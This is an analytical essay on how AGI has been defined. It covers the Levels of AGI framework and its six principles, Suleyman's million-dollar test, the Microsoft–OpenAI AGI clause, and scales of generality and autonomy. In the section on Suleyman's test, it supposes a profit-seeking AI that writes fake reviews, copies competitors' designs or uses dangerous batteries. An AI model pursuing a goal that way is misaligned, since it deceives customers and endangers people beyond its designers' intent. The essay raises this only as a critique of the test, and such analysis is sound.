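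Willison takes the phrase about technology progress to mean that the AGI clause is dead. The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026) also reports that the companies scrapped it. A person familiar with Microsoft's position told the newspaper, "We gave up exclusivity in return for certainty", and said the company no longer had to fear OpenAI triggering the clause.

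Microsoft was thus willing to give up something valuable to stop its rights from depending on the definition. This doesn't prove that the charter's definition is bad. People can pursue a mission without knowing exactly when they have achieved it, but when billions of dollars depend on a contract, both sides must be able to agree on whether and when its conditions were met. Perhaps no definition of AGI could have met that standard in 2026. Anyone who wants to use AGI as a trigger in a law or treaty should expect similar trouble, because the parties would again have strong reasons to prefer different readings. The charter itself has such a trigger, since OpenAI commits to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first, and to help that project instead. A dispute about what AGI means could therefore also become a dispute about whether OpenAI must keep this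 promise.

### Suleyman's million-dollar test

In 2023, Suleyman proposed the concept of artificial capable intelligence (ACI), which Morris and colleagues describe as AI with enough performance and generality to accomplish complex, multi-step tasks in the open world. To pass his test for ACI, the "Modern Turing Test", an AI would have to turn a $100,000 investment into $1 million on an online retail platform within a few months (Suleyman, 2023, *My new Turing test would see if AI can make $1 million*).

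Fortune (2023) lists some of what the AI would have to do: come up with an original product, write a business plan, find manufacturers and put the product on sale. It would presumably also need to negotiate prices and respond to late shipments and customer complaints.

Suleyman said he wanted to know whether the machine could make "a meaningful impact in the world", not whether it was intelligent as such. *Can AI take $100,000 & legally turn it into $1 million* (Agarwal, 2026) reports that he has since described ACI as a milestone on the way to AGI. So, like Turing and Searle, he was not trying to define AGI.

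Morris and colleagues praise Suleyman's test for requiring a complex task that people value, which is the main idea they take from him. They think such tasks may have more ecological validity than many AI benchmarks, and they see Marcus's five tasks as similar in spirit. The requirement doesn't depend on money, since organising a school trip or nursing someone through an illness also takes many steps in an unpredictable world.

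Their first objection is that making a million dollars is much narrower than economically valuable work in general. A superb online retailer may know nothing about law or teaching. But the test is also extremely hard in one respect, because few experienced retailers could multiply their money tenfold in a few months. Morris and colleagues nevertheless match Suleyman's formulation to "Competent AGI", which requires a system to equal the median skilled adult at most tasks. The match makes sense for ACI as a general concept, but a system at that level would probably fail the test.

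They also object that a system aiming only at profit could create alignment risks, because it might pursue its goal in ways its designers never wanted. For example, it could write fake reviews, copy a competitor's design or save money by using a dangerous battery. Agarwal reports that when Suleyman repeated the test in January 2026, he asked whether an agent could make the money "legally". This condition excludes the worst methods but still allows an AI to sell worthless supplements with carefully worded claims. However, the objection about alignment concerns the danger of running the test. A dangerous test can still be informative, since an AI that made its million by fraud would have demonstrated a worrying amount of capability.

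A more basic difficulty is that an AI can pass by luck. An AI with no skill could stake all its money on a bet with a one in ten chance of paying out tenfold, and it would pass 10% of the time. A company that ran a thousand copies could then expect about a hundred successes. The rule about retail platforms excludes casinos, but selling a fashionable product can be a similar gamble. A single success therefore shows very little unless the examiner knows how many attempts failed. A better version would run the test many times and count the losses as well as the profits.

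The result of Suleyman's test also depends on other sellers. A very capable retail agent may find many profitable products that nobody else has noticed if only one company has it. But if every company uses the same agent, thousands of copies will find the same products and compete until most of the profit is gone, so the agent fails the test even though it is as capable as before. The objection about deployment that Morris and colleagues raised against the charter applies much better to this test, which does require an AI to earn money in an open market.

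### Huang's billion-dollar app

Jensen Huang's claim in March 2026 that AGI had already been achieved relied on a similar standard, an AI agent that creates a billion-dollar app. The sum is far higher than Suleyman's, but the standard is arguably easier to meet. Suleyman fixed the starting money and the deadline, so an examiner could at least repeat his test. Huang's standard requires only one hit app and does not limit how many agents may try or how much they may spend, so with enough attempts one might succeed mostly by chance.

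Huang's claim implied little, since he himself thinks such agents could not build Nvidia. Building the company took decades of chip design, manufacturing agreements and decisions about which markets to enter, and a mistake in any of them could have been very expensive. If agents can produce a hit but can't do work like this, they may still be far from outperforming humans at most economically valuable work.

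## The six principles and how they were drawn from the nine definitions

Morris and colleagues criticised OpenAI's charter for seeming to require deployment, and praised Suleyman's test for setting a task that people value. Both judgements reappear as general rules in the next part of their paper, which sets out six principles and argues that any definition of AGI should meet all of them. The title of each principle begins with "Focus on" and continues:

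1. Capabilities, not Processes
2. Generality and Performance
3. Cognitive and Metacognitive, but not Physical, Tasks
4. Potential, not Deployment
5. Ecological Validity
6. the Path to AGI, not a Single Endpoint

The second and sixth principles shaped their table of levels, and the other four concern what a test of AGI should measure.

### Capabilities, not processes

A definition that follows this principle specifies what a system can do but not how. The system need not think or understand as people do, or have consciousness or sentience (the ability to have feelings), although Morris and colleagues add that these may be interesting research topics. A giant look-up table could qualify as AGI if it answered enough questions well enough. Searle's strong AI fails because it requires a mind, and Gubrud's definition because it requires the complexity of a brain.

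Morris and colleagues defend the principle partly by noting that most of the nine definitions already concern what an AGI can do. In their discussion of Turing, they also argue that a machine's capabilities are easier to measure than whether it can think, and more important for judging its effects.

However, tests alone may not reveal what a system can do. Suppose two medical programs give the right dose in all 500 test cases. One calculates the dose from the patient's weight and kidney function. The other has only learned the usual dose of each drug, which happened to suit every test patient. The second program could poison a frail patient, and an examiner could foresee this only by looking at how it works. This problem is especially serious for AGI because, as Morris and colleagues accept, nobody can list every task a sufficiently general system could do. Any claim that a system is general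 therefore goes well beyond the tasks examiners have tried.

But this objection shows only that evidence about processes is useful, not that processes belong in the definition. Engineers define a bridge's strength by the load it can carry, and they inspect the steel to estimate that load without breaking the bridge. Similarly, an examiner could use mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a neural network computes its outputs, to judge whether a capability will persist outside the test.

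Morris and colleagues leave room in a footnote for future definitions to include such evidence. This suggests that they exclude processes partly because nobody can measure them well yet, which would make the principle temporary. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024), a critical study of AGI definitions, mentions a reason that would hold even if interpretability were perfect. Whether a machine needs human-like processes to achieve human-like results is an empirical question, and a definition should not settle it.

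### Generality and performance

Under this principle, a definition must require both a wide range of tasks and a standard of performance on them. Such a definition excludes a chess computer, however strong, and a chatbot that attempts everything but does most of it badly.

Morris and colleagues write that all nine definitions emphasise generality to some degree, while some leave out performance. But Searle's strong AI sets no range of tasks, and Suleyman's test covers a single line of business. Morris and colleagues criticise only Agüera y Arcas and Norvig for neglecting performance, although those two did claim that the models performed competently. Shanahan's definition neglects it more clearly, since it doesn't specify how well a machine must do the tasks it learns.

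Blili-Hamelin and colleagues point out that Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, does not require breadth for matching human intelligence, because he is interested in whether machines can match or exceed what human intelligence achieves. They also note that few people are good at everything, and that whether a machine good at everything would be desirable is a question of values. A definition of AGI can avoid most of this dispute. Requiring breadth is faithful to the word "general", and someone who thinks nobody should build such a machine can use the same definition to say so.

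The principle counts both breadth and skill but doesn't specify how to weigh one against the other. For example, it can't determine on its own whether a system that equals the median professional at 90% of tasks is closer to AGI than one that equals the best professionals at 60%.

### Cognitive and metacognitive, but not physical, tasks

Morris and colleagues use "cognitive" to mean non-physical. They suggest that the ability to do physical tasks makes a system more general but should not be a prerequisite for AGI. They do consider metacognitive abilities a prerequisite. One such ability is knowing when to ask for help, which an examiner can test by mixing clear instructions with ambiguous ones and checking whether the system asks only about the ambiguous ones.

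The title of this principle has changed. *Levels of AGI* (Morris, 2024), a summary published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute in January 2024, gives it as "Focus on Cognitive and Metacognitive Tasks". The June 2024 version of the paper adds "but not Physical", which names what a definition should leave out.

The longer title is stricter than the explanation beneath it because it excludes physical tasks. If two systems are equally good at office work but only one can also repair a boiler, the explanation makes that one more general, while the title makes them equally general. The table of levels follows the title, describing a general system as one that can do a wide range of non-physical tasks.

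Leaving out physical tasks also makes AGI less general than the name suggests, since cooking, nursing and building make up much of what people do. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call the exclusion "unexplained" and find it especially puzzling in a paper that calls for measurable definitions. Physical tasks seem no harder to measure than mental ones, and it is easier to check whether a robot has made coffee than whether a machine has written a good novel. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues consider ranking the mental above the physical a value judgement that may influence which machines companies build.

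They were criticising the 2023 version. The June 2024 version does give reasons, but they are weak. One is that most definitions focus on cognitive tasks, which doesn't show that they should. Another is that machines' physical abilities lag behind their others. But a definition shouldn't drop a requirement because machines are bad at it. By that reasoning, it could also have dropped factual accuracy because the chatbots of 2023 got facts wrong. Morris and colleagues also concede, citing an earlier book by Shanahan, that a system may need a body to learn enough about the world to succeed at some cognitive tasks. Having a body would then be part of one route to AGI without being part of the definition.

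A better defence is that people can lose almost all movement and remain generally intelligent, as Chen and his co-authors argued with the example of Stephen Hawking. A system that could do all the mental work would also have most of the effects that make people care about AGI. But people could not then infer from an announcement of AGI whether machines can replace plumbers or nurses, and anyone using the term in a forecast about jobs would need to say so.

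### Potential, not deployment

A system that demonstrates it can do the required tasks at the required level is an AGI, whether or not anyone has released it. Morris and colleagues contrast a definition based on how much labour AI has replaced, which would require deployment, with one based on how much it could replace. They mentioned legal, ethical and social obstacles to deployment when discussing the charter. Here they add safety concerns, which also should not affect whether a system qualifies.

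The principle also makes some tests safer. Morris and colleagues lean towards including dangerous abilities, such as deception and advanced biochemistry, in a test of AGI, because most of these abilities also have good uses. Since the principle doesn't require deployment, examiners can test these abilities in an isolated environment instead of observing them in the open world. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that publishing such a test could still help malicious people improve a system's dangerous abilities.

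It can be hard to establish what a system can do before people use it, as one of the paper's own examples shows. Morris and colleagues rate DALL-E 2, an image generator that OpenAI released in 2022, as "Expert" at its one task because it draws better than most people can. But they think it may be only "Competent" in practice, since most users can't write the instructions that produce its best images. Their evidence includes user studies and online markets where skilled users sell such instructions. They conclude that tests should measure "deployed rather than idealized performance", which is difficult to reconcile with the principle of focusing on potential, since that principle supports the higher rating.

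A definition can satisfy both principles by distinguishing realistic use from public release. Airlines assess pilots in simulators without endangering passengers, and an examiner could similarly ask a hundred ordinary people to work with an unreleased system. The definition would still need to specify whether the users are ordinary people or experts, because DALL-E 2 gets a different rating in each case. Some work is also hard to simulate. For example, a week-long trial can't show whether a system would keep a customer's trust for five years.

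The six principles leave room for quite different definitions. *How Far Are We From AGI* (2024), a survey of research on the subject, adopts them but defines three levels of its own and puts more weight on deployment. A system at the second level should be ready for real-world deployment and able to complete complex tasks without human intervention. This doesn't strictly break the principle that a definition shouldn't require deployment, because a system can be ready without being deployed. But readiness normally includes safety, which Morris and colleagues had listed among the obstacles that a definition should ignore. The third level goes beyond the six principles, because the system must be able to improve itself fully without human help, even when its goal is vague.

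### Ecological validity

Under this principle, the tasks used to test for AGI should resemble real tasks that people value. Morris and colleagues include social and artistic value as well as economic value. They accept that such tasks may be harder to score automatically than traditional ones.

A more recent criticism of benchmarks supports the principle. In their 2025 paper against treating AGI as the goal of AI research, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that high scores often fail to predict how well a model works in real applications.

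People value different tasks. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that "human-level intelligence" has no well-defined reference point, because people differ in culture, education and access to tools, and there is no standard set of tasks or agreed way to combine abilities into one score. For example, a group of farmers and a group of lawyers might each list the hundred mental tasks they consider most valuable. A system that drafts excellent contracts but can't tell when a cow is ill might pass a test based on the lawyers' list and fail one based on the farmers'.

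The disagreement may matter less than this suggests. The farmers and lawyers would probably both include understanding a spoken request, planning a day's work and explaining a decision to a colleague. An examiner could also publish the score for each task and check whether the verdict changes when different people choose the weights. If a system passes under every reasonable set of weights, the two groups don't need to agree. If it passes under only some, its status depends on what one values.

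Morris and colleagues want a wide range of people to help choose the tasks, and they want a procedure for proposing and agreeing on new ones. They don't explain how people with different values would reach agreement. But dropping the principle wouldn't avoid the problem, because someone would still have to choose the tasks and might pick whatever is easiest to score, which also favours some abilities over others.

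### The path to AGI, not a single endpoint

Morris and colleagues modelled this principle on the levels of driving automation published by SAE International, an engineering standards body. Those levels let people discuss progress and policy without first agreeing on when a car counts as self-driving. Morris and colleagues want each level of AGI to have its own tests, list of risks, and description of how people would work with systems at that level.

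*Levels of AGI* also presents its levels as a way for several definitions to coexist. For example, it places Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's definition at "Emerging AGI", one level below those of Legg, Shanahan and Suleyman. It places the definition in OpenAI's charter at a level called "Virtuoso AGI" in the June 2024 version and later renamed "Exceptional AGI".

This arrangement hides some differences. Legg's and Shanahan's definitions share a level, although only Shanahan's would include a machine that has no skills yet but can learn them. A scale works better for definitions that disagree about how much ability is needed than for those that disagree about which kind.

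Some uses of the term also need a single endpoint. A contract or law, for example, has to specify when a duty begins. A table of levels can help, because the parties can name a level instead of arguing about the word "AGI". But they would still need to determine whether a system had reached that level, and a table with five boundaries allows more such disputes than a definition with one.

### How the nine cases fare

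Morris and colleagues did not score their nine cases against the six principles, so the ratings below are an interpretation, based mainly on each definition's wording. Some principles only forbid something, and a definition meets these by leaving it out. For example, a definition that doesn't mention deployment meets the fourth principle. "Silent" means that a definition leaves out something a principle requires, without contradicting it. A case that consists of a definition and a test fails if either one fails.

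| Case | Capabilities | Generality and performance | Cognitive and metacognitive, not physical | Potential | Ecological validity | Path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing's test | Meets | Fails | Silent | Meets | Fails | Fails |
| Searle's strong AI | Fails | Silent | Silent | Meets | Silent | Fails |
| Gubrud | Fails | Meets | Meets | Meets | Meets | Fails |
| Legg and Goertzel | Meets | Meets | Silent | Meets | Silent | Fails |
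| Shanahan | Meets | Silent | Meets | Meets | Silent | Fails |
| OpenAI's charter | Meets | Meets | Silent | Meets | Meets | Fails |
| Marcus | Meets | Meets | Fails | Meets | Meets | Fails |
| Suleyman | Meets | Fails | Silent | Fails | Meets | Fails |
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig | Meets | Meets | Meets | Meets | Silent | Silent |

Several ratings are debatable. Morris and colleagues would probably fail the charter on potential because they read it as implying deployment, and fail Agüera y Arcas and Norvig on performance. Gubrud meets the third principle because he required systems to acquire general knowledge and wanted them to replace human brains, not bodies. Marcus fails it only because one of his five tasks takes place in a kitchen. Gubrud, OpenAI and Suleyman meet the ecological validity principle because they refer to real work, but a stricter reader could fail all three for ignoring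 tasks that have no military or economic use.

None of the nine definitions meets the last principle, and none meets all of the other five. The principles therefore can't describe what the definitions have in common.

### Do the cases support the principles?

Morris describes the paper as analysing the nine cases "to develop six principles". In the paper itself, Morris and colleagues write more cautiously that they identified properties and commonalities that they "feel contribute to a clear, operationalizable definition". A property can therefore be on the list because it is common among the definitions or because it seems useful, and these are very different kinds of support.

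The focus on capabilities and the preference for non-physical tasks are both common among the nine definitions. Metacognition is less common, and Morris and colleagues took it mainly from Shanahan and Marcus. They derived ecological validity mainly from Suleyman's emphasis on complex tasks and partly from Marcus. The principle about deployment corrects a fault they saw in the charter. The principle about the path doesn't come from any of the nine definitions and is based on the comparison with self-driving cars.

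Even where most of the definitions agree, their agreement depends on which nine Morris and colleagues chose. They call the nine "prominent examples" but don't explain how they selected them, so a reader can't tell whether the nine are typical or whether a different group would have picked others. Legg is an author of both the paper and one of the definitions. The acknowledgements thank Shanahan and Agüera y Arcas for helpful discussions, and Shanahan's definition is the only one the paper doesn't criticise. None of this is improper, since prominent researchers in a small field often know each other.

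Aguilera Briones explains the selection of definitions more openly in a 2026 preprint. To be included, a definition had to be precise enough to show what it measures, and come from a named author, laboratory or standards body. It also had to appear in a peer-reviewed publication or formal report, or be the working position of an influential organisation. Critics can use these criteria to argue that a particular definition should have been included. Searle's strong AI would probably have been left out, because it doesn't specify anything to measure. Applying the criteria still takes judgement, and Aguilera Briones acknowledges selecting and scoring the definitions alone, without an independent check.

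Other cases could have changed the list. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues discuss an "employment test" that the AI researcher Nils Nilsson proposed in 2005, which measures progress by the share of human jobs that machines can do acceptably. Including it would have given the principle about the path to AGI the support it lacks. They also discuss Bostrom's comparison of machines with the combined intellectual ability of all humanity. Including that would have raised the question of whether to compare an AGI with individuals or groups, which none of the six principles addresses.

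Morris and colleagues also used the principles to judge the cases before they had finished deriving them. They adopted the focus on capabilities while discussing Turing, the first case, and praised OpenAI's charter, the sixth, for satisfying it. When a case conflicted with a principle, they kept the principle. They noted that Marcus's cooking task requires a body, which most definitions do not, and suggested that OpenAI had not meant to include physical work.

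This is circular, but not necessarily in a bad way. In the method philosophers call "reflective equilibrium", one adjusts general principles to fit judgements about cases, and those judgements to fit the principles, until they agree. The method works only if a case can sometimes lead one to revise or reject a principle. Morris and colleagues may have revised their principles before publication, but the paper gives no sign of this and doesn't describe any principle that they considered and gave up.

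The nine definitions are better understood as illustrations of what goes wrong when a definition ignores a principle. The Turing Test, for example, rewards a model for making typing errors. Each principle still needs its own argument, and these arguments differ in quality. The argument for judging systems by their capabilities doesn't depend on how many people have defined AGI that way, whereas the argument for excluding physical tasks relies much more on other definitions and is therefore weakened more by the lack of a rule for selecting them.

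### The charge of hidden values

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues criticize the framework more generally for presenting choices about values as if they were technical. They consider intelligence a "thick" concept, meaning that it both describes and evaluates, and they think a definition of AGI can't and shouldn't avoid such evaluations. They object that people with different values can't properly debate a choice that nobody has acknowledged.

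They say the paper begins with a "deflationary" aim. It seems to offer only a common language, much as a psychologist might use "general intelligence" as shorthand for the fact that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, without claiming to have found the cause. They argue that Morris and colleagues then go beyond this aim. If only measurability mattered, for example, there would be no reason to include artistic and social tasks, which are harder to measure than profit. Morris and colleagues include these tasks because they think them worth doing.

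That example is correct, but it hardly shows concealment. Morris and colleagues state openly that tests should reflect what people value, which includes more than money, and their position paper argues for what a definition "should" do. The charge is stronger where they give little or no argument for a choice, as with physical tasks.

It is also strong in the case of Suleyman's test, which Morris and colleagues criticised partly for its alignment risks. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues infer that avoiding such risks is an unstated requirement of the framework. None of the six principles covers this requirement, so a test could satisfy all six and still be dangerous to run. Morris and colleagues could add a seventh principle about safety, or drop the objection.

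Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also doubt that one set of standards can be best for comparing models, assessing risks and measuring progress. Someone who worries mainly about human extinction may want to track different abilities from someone who worries about the harm AI already does. Morris and colleagues partly answer this objection by adding a separate scale for how much autonomy people give a system and by arguing that risk also depends on the task, the setting and the user. But their ratings of ability still combine many skills, so a regulator worried about biological weapons would learn little from a system's overall level.

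The comparison with self-driving cars has a similar problem. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite research by Hopkins and Schwanen, who found that the driving levels simplify communication but also encourage people to see automation as the future of transport, and favour a vision led by technical experts. No level represents a city's goal of having fewer cars. Similarly, AGI levels that rise towards superintelligence may suggest that reaching a higher level is progress. Morris and colleagues partly counter this reading by stressing that people may reasonably choose to use no AI for some purposes, such as education or enjoyment, even when very capable systems exist. However, this point concerns how people use AGI and leaves open whether anyone should build it.

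Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that even the wish for measurable definitions favours some people over others. They draw on sociological research which found that common measures help large institutions to coordinate and to automate decisions, while less powerful groups sometimes protect what they care about by insisting that nobody can measure it. Measures can also change what they measure, as rankings have changed universities. This is a reason to be careful about how institutions use a rating, but not a good reason to prefer a vague definition. A vague definition can also give power to whoever interprets it, as the contract between Microsoft and OpenAI showed.

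The final concern of Blili-Hamelin and colleagues is who makes the choices. Morris and colleagues call for a wide range of perspectives on the choice of tasks, and mention those of different organisations and disciplines. This would include a psychologist at another company, but not necessarily a call-centre worker whose job the system might take. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want the people whom AI affects to have a say. They doubt that it is enough for experts to be open about their choices, since many people lack the specialist knowledge to propose alternatives. Their example is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, where developed nations contributed 89% of the government reviews of a summary for policymakers.

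They regard expertise as indispensable and don't suggest putting every technical question to a vote. One method they mention is a citizens' assembly, in which a selected group of ordinary people debates an issue. An assembly could help decide whether the tasks should include caring for a confused elderly person and how much that task should count. It would be less suited to judging whether a particular system's score on the task is reliable.

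## Levels of performance and generality

Morris and colleagues combined two of their principles in one table, with levels of performance as rows and generality as columns. The version below gives one of their examples for each cell. They describe their ratings, which date from 2023, as approximate.

| Level | Performance required | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small tasks online |
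| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | SHRDLU, a rule-based program from 1971 | ChatGPT, as rated in 2023 |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None in 2023 |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, a grammar checker | None in 2023 |
| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue | None in 2023 |
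| 5: Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None in 2023 (would be artificial superintelligence) |

A narrow system handles a clearly defined task or set of tasks, while a general system handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including metacognitive ones such as learning new skills.

From the Competent level up, the percentiles refer only to adults who have the relevant skill. A system at the 90th percentile for English writing does at least as well as 90% of adults who are literate and fluent in English. The step from Emerging to Competent is larger than the names suggest because the comparison changes from people without the skill to people who have it.

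Morris and colleagues don't always follow this rule. They rated DALL-E 2 "Expert" by comparing it with most people, and might have rated it lower if they had compared it with people who can draw well.

Level 0 is for systems that aren't AI, however well they perform. A calculator is at this level even though it multiplies better than anyone alive. This classification depends on how a calculator works, so it fits awkwardly with the principle that only capabilities should count.

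The top level of performance is also unusual because it partly depends on breadth. Morris and colleagues expect that a superintelligence might widen the range of tasks by doing things no person can, such as decoding thoughts from brain signals or communicating with animals. A system that had any success at such a task would by definition outperform all humans.

### The earlier definitions and the chatbots of 2023

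Several earlier definitions of AGI correspond to different levels. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's corresponds to Emerging AGI, those of Legg, Shanahan and Suleyman to Competent AGI, and the one in OpenAI's charter to Exceptional AGI. A system could therefore be an AGI by Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's definition and still be three levels below the one in OpenAI's charter.

The 2025 revision renamed the "Virtuoso" level "Exceptional", a name taken from *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), another Google DeepMind paper. The paper says only that the new name better captures this level of capability. The threshold is still the 99th percentile, so the two names are interchangeable.

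The revision did not update the ratings of AI systems. It still describes the leading language models "as of this writing in September 2023", so their rating of Emerging AGI does not apply to later models.

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* misreports this judgement when it says that the framework placed current systems at "Competent" narrow AI "rather than any level of genuine AGI". The mistake is understandable because the table lists language models twice. They appear under Competent Narrow AI for a few tasks, such as short essays, and under Emerging AGI, which is one of the framework's AGI levels, for their performance across a wide range of tasks. It is still reasonable to say that they fell short of what many people meant by AGI, since Morris and colleagues thought Competent AGI was the best match for many earlier definitions.

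*Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024) makes a smaller mistake in saying that the Go program AlphaGo is rated Superhuman. The table rates AlphaGo and Deep Blue as Exceptional and later game programs such as AlphaZero as Superhuman.

### Rating a system on twenty tasks

A system's overall level depends on the minimum performance it reaches on most tasks. A Competent AGI must equal or beat the median skilled adult at most cognitive tasks, but it may be Expert or Superhuman at some. To rate a system, an examiner would count the tasks on which it reaches each threshold, then find the highest threshold it reaches on enough of them.

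Suppose a system takes a test of 20 varied cognitive tasks and gets these results:

| Threshold | Tasks on which the system reaches it | Share of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Better than unskilled people | 20 | 100% |
| 50th percentile of skilled adults | 16 | 80% |
| 90th percentile | 11 | 55% |
| 99th percentile | 4 | 20% |

A task on which the system reaches the 99th percentile also counts towards the lower thresholds. If "most" means more than half, the system is an Expert AGI, because it reaches the 90th percentile of skilled adults on 11 of the 20 tasks. If "most" means at least 80%, the system is a Competent AGI. If "most" means at least 90%, it is only an Emerging AGI, the same level as the 2023 chatbots.

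The result can also depend on a single task. Under the first rule, if the system fell from the 90th percentile to the 89th on one task, it would be an expert at exactly half of the tasks and would be rated Competent instead. Under the 80% rule, a similar drop below the median would turn a Competent AGI into an Emerging one.

Morris and colleagues decline to say what share is enough, and their hints conflict. They write that a system can be assumed to have a given level if it passes "the majority" of a future AGI benchmark at that level, which suggests that the example is an Expert AGI. But they also expect the required share to be very high, which suggests that it is an Emerging AGI. They add that finding tasks people can typically do but a system can't is enough to show that the system isn't an AGI at that level. Taken literally, this would allow hardly any failures.

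They think the share should probably be below 100%, because broad but imperfect ability would already have large effects, and individual people are generally intelligent without being equally good at everything. They consider it an open research question how much imperfection is compatible with generality. Fixing a number would also mean little until researchers agree on the tasks, because completing 90% of an easy list may be less impressive than completing 60% of a hard one.

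They also leave open whether some tasks should be compulsory. If every level above Emerging required competence at learning new skills, and this was one of the four tasks on which the example system fell below the median, the system would be an Emerging AGI regardless of what share of tasks the higher levels required.

Morris and colleagues recommend that developers describe a model's mix of performance levels in its model card, a document that sets out its abilities and limits. In the example, the four counts are more informative than any of the three possible labels. A list of the tasks would be better still, since it matters whether the system's four best subjects include poetry or chemical engineering.

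### Generality as a matter of degree

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, object that the table treats a system as either narrow or general, when generality comes in degrees. They argue that one needs to know how general an AI agent is to make reasonable forecasts of its effects. Their own scale has six levels:

| Level | What the agent can do |
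|---|---|
| G.0 | No task in any domain |
| G.1 | Master one task, such as a single game |
| G.2 | Master a set of closely related tasks, such as board games |
| G.3 | Operate successfully in several domains that need different cognitive abilities |
| G.4 | Operate successfully in the majority of human cognitive domains |
| G.5 | Do the full range of human cognitive tasks |

On the new scale, AlphaGo is rated G.1 and a Waymo self-driving car G.2, because driving combines several related tasks. The original table would put both in its narrow column, so the new scale captures a difference that the table misses. ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a later model that can use tools such as a web browser, are both rated G.3. Claude could do more, but both models worked in several domains without covering most of them.

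The objection applies to the table's columns but not to the idea behind them. Morris and colleagues define generality as the range of tasks on which a system reaches a given threshold, and that range can be wider or narrower. Burnell and colleagues describe the framework as treating intelligence as continuous and multidimensional. In the twenty-task example, the system's generality is 80% at the Competent threshold and 55% at the Expert threshold. The table reduces each figure to a yes or no, depending on whether it counts as "most". Once there was an agreed list of tasks, publishing the percentages would answer the objection without a new scale.

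Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's lower levels require mastery, but G.3 and G.4 only require an agent to operate successfully, and they don't set a standard for success. A system that did mediocre work in every domain could therefore be rated high or low, depending on what counts as success. G.4 also requires a "majority" of domains, so an examiner would have to decide, for example, whether law is one domain or whether contracts and criminal defence are separate domains.

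*Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) instead adds a column, "specialized generalist intelligence", between narrow and general AI, and gives medical systems such as Med-Gemini as early examples. The new column covers systems that are unusually good in one field but less good in others, though the boundaries between columns are still undefined.

People comparing these scales can easily confuse performance with generality. For example, *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) repeats the objection that generality has only two values, but also describes the five performance levels as gradations of generality. A chess program that improves from Competent to Superhuman gets much better at chess without becoming more general.

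### The comparison with self-driving cars

Morris and colleagues took the idea of using levels from SAE International's levels of driving automation, which measure something different. As Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe the SAE levels, the human does all the driving at Level 0 and has help from one automated system at Level 1. At Level 2, the car combines several automated functions, but the driver must stay engaged. At Level 3, the car can do all the driving under certain conditions, but the driver must be ready to take over. At Level 4, the driver no longer has to intervene under those conditions, and at Level 5, the car never needs a driver.

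These levels describe how much of the driving a car does and where it can do it, not how well it drives compared with the median driver or the best 1% of drivers. A car could work without a driver and still brake too late more often than a careful person would. The step from Level 4 to Level 5 is mainly a gain in breadth. For example, a car that could drive itself only in one city in good weather might become able to do so everywhere.

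The driving levels also cover a single activity. Engineers can list most of what driving involves, even if unusual situations keep turning up, but nobody can do this for all cognitive tasks, so it is much harder to say when a system has reached a level of AGI. The level numbers on the two scales don't correspond either, since Morris and colleagues think a car at driving Level 5 would probably be a Level 4 or 5 Narrow AI.

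### The separate scale for autonomy

The driving levels are more like a second scale in the same paper, which describes how people and AI divide the work. Such scales are older than self-driving cars. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them back to Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels of automation for controlling undersea vehicles remotely. Morris and colleagues say that earlier scales focused on how much control designers hand over to a computer, while theirs focuses on how people and AI work together.

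| Autonomy level | Division of work | Example | AI likely to make it workable | Example risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | The human does everything | Sketching with a pencil | None | No new risks |
| 1: Tool | The human controls the task and automates routine parts | Checking grammar | Competent Narrow AI | Loss of skills |
| 2: Consultant | The AI does substantial work, but only on request | Summarising documents | Expert Narrow AI or Emerging AGI | Too much trust in the AI |
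| 3: Collaborator | The human and the AI work as equals | Training with a chess program | Expert Narrow AI or Competent AGI | One-sided emotional attachment |
| 4: Expert | The AI leads, with human guidance or help | Making scientific discoveries | Expert AGI | Mass job losses |
| 5: Agent | The AI is fully autonomous | Personal assistant (not yet possible in 2023) | Exceptional AGI or superintelligence | Misalignment |

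Morris and colleagues say that greater capability "unlocks" higher levels of autonomy, meaning it makes them possible or likely to work in practice. Designers and users still choose which level to use. Even if fully self-driving cars were widely available, people might want manual driving for lessons, driving tests, enjoyment or weather that interferes with the sensors.

A narrow system usually needs a higher performance rating than a general one to unlock the same autonomy level. For example, an Emerging AGI is likely to make a useful consultant, while a narrow system would need to be Expert. A general system's abilities are uneven, so an Emerging AGI may be Competent or even Expert at some tasks, and people can consult it about those. The three highest autonomy levels may also require metacognitive and social abilities, such as knowing when to ask for help and understanding what a user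 wants.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, go further and treat autonomy as a design decision separate from capability. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, while a less capable one can work alone on a simple, well-defined task. They name their five levels after the user's role, in order of increasing autonomy: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The term "consultant" can cause confusion, because here it means a human who advises a largely independent AI, while in Morris et al.'s scale it means an AI that waits for requests.

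The less capable agent shows that the word "unlock" is misleading, because nothing in the framework stops a company from leaving an unreliable agent unsupervised. The autonomy table also lists only very capable general systems as likely to make full autonomy workable, although a car that never needed a driver would be fully autonomous despite being narrow. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate the Waymo car as more autonomous than either of the chatbots they assess, even though it is less general.

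*Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) proposes a binding maximum level of autonomy for each level of capability. An agent with the abilities of a junior operator, for example, may go no higher than the third level of autonomy. Capability helps determine how much autonomy to allow, but is not enough to decide it alone.

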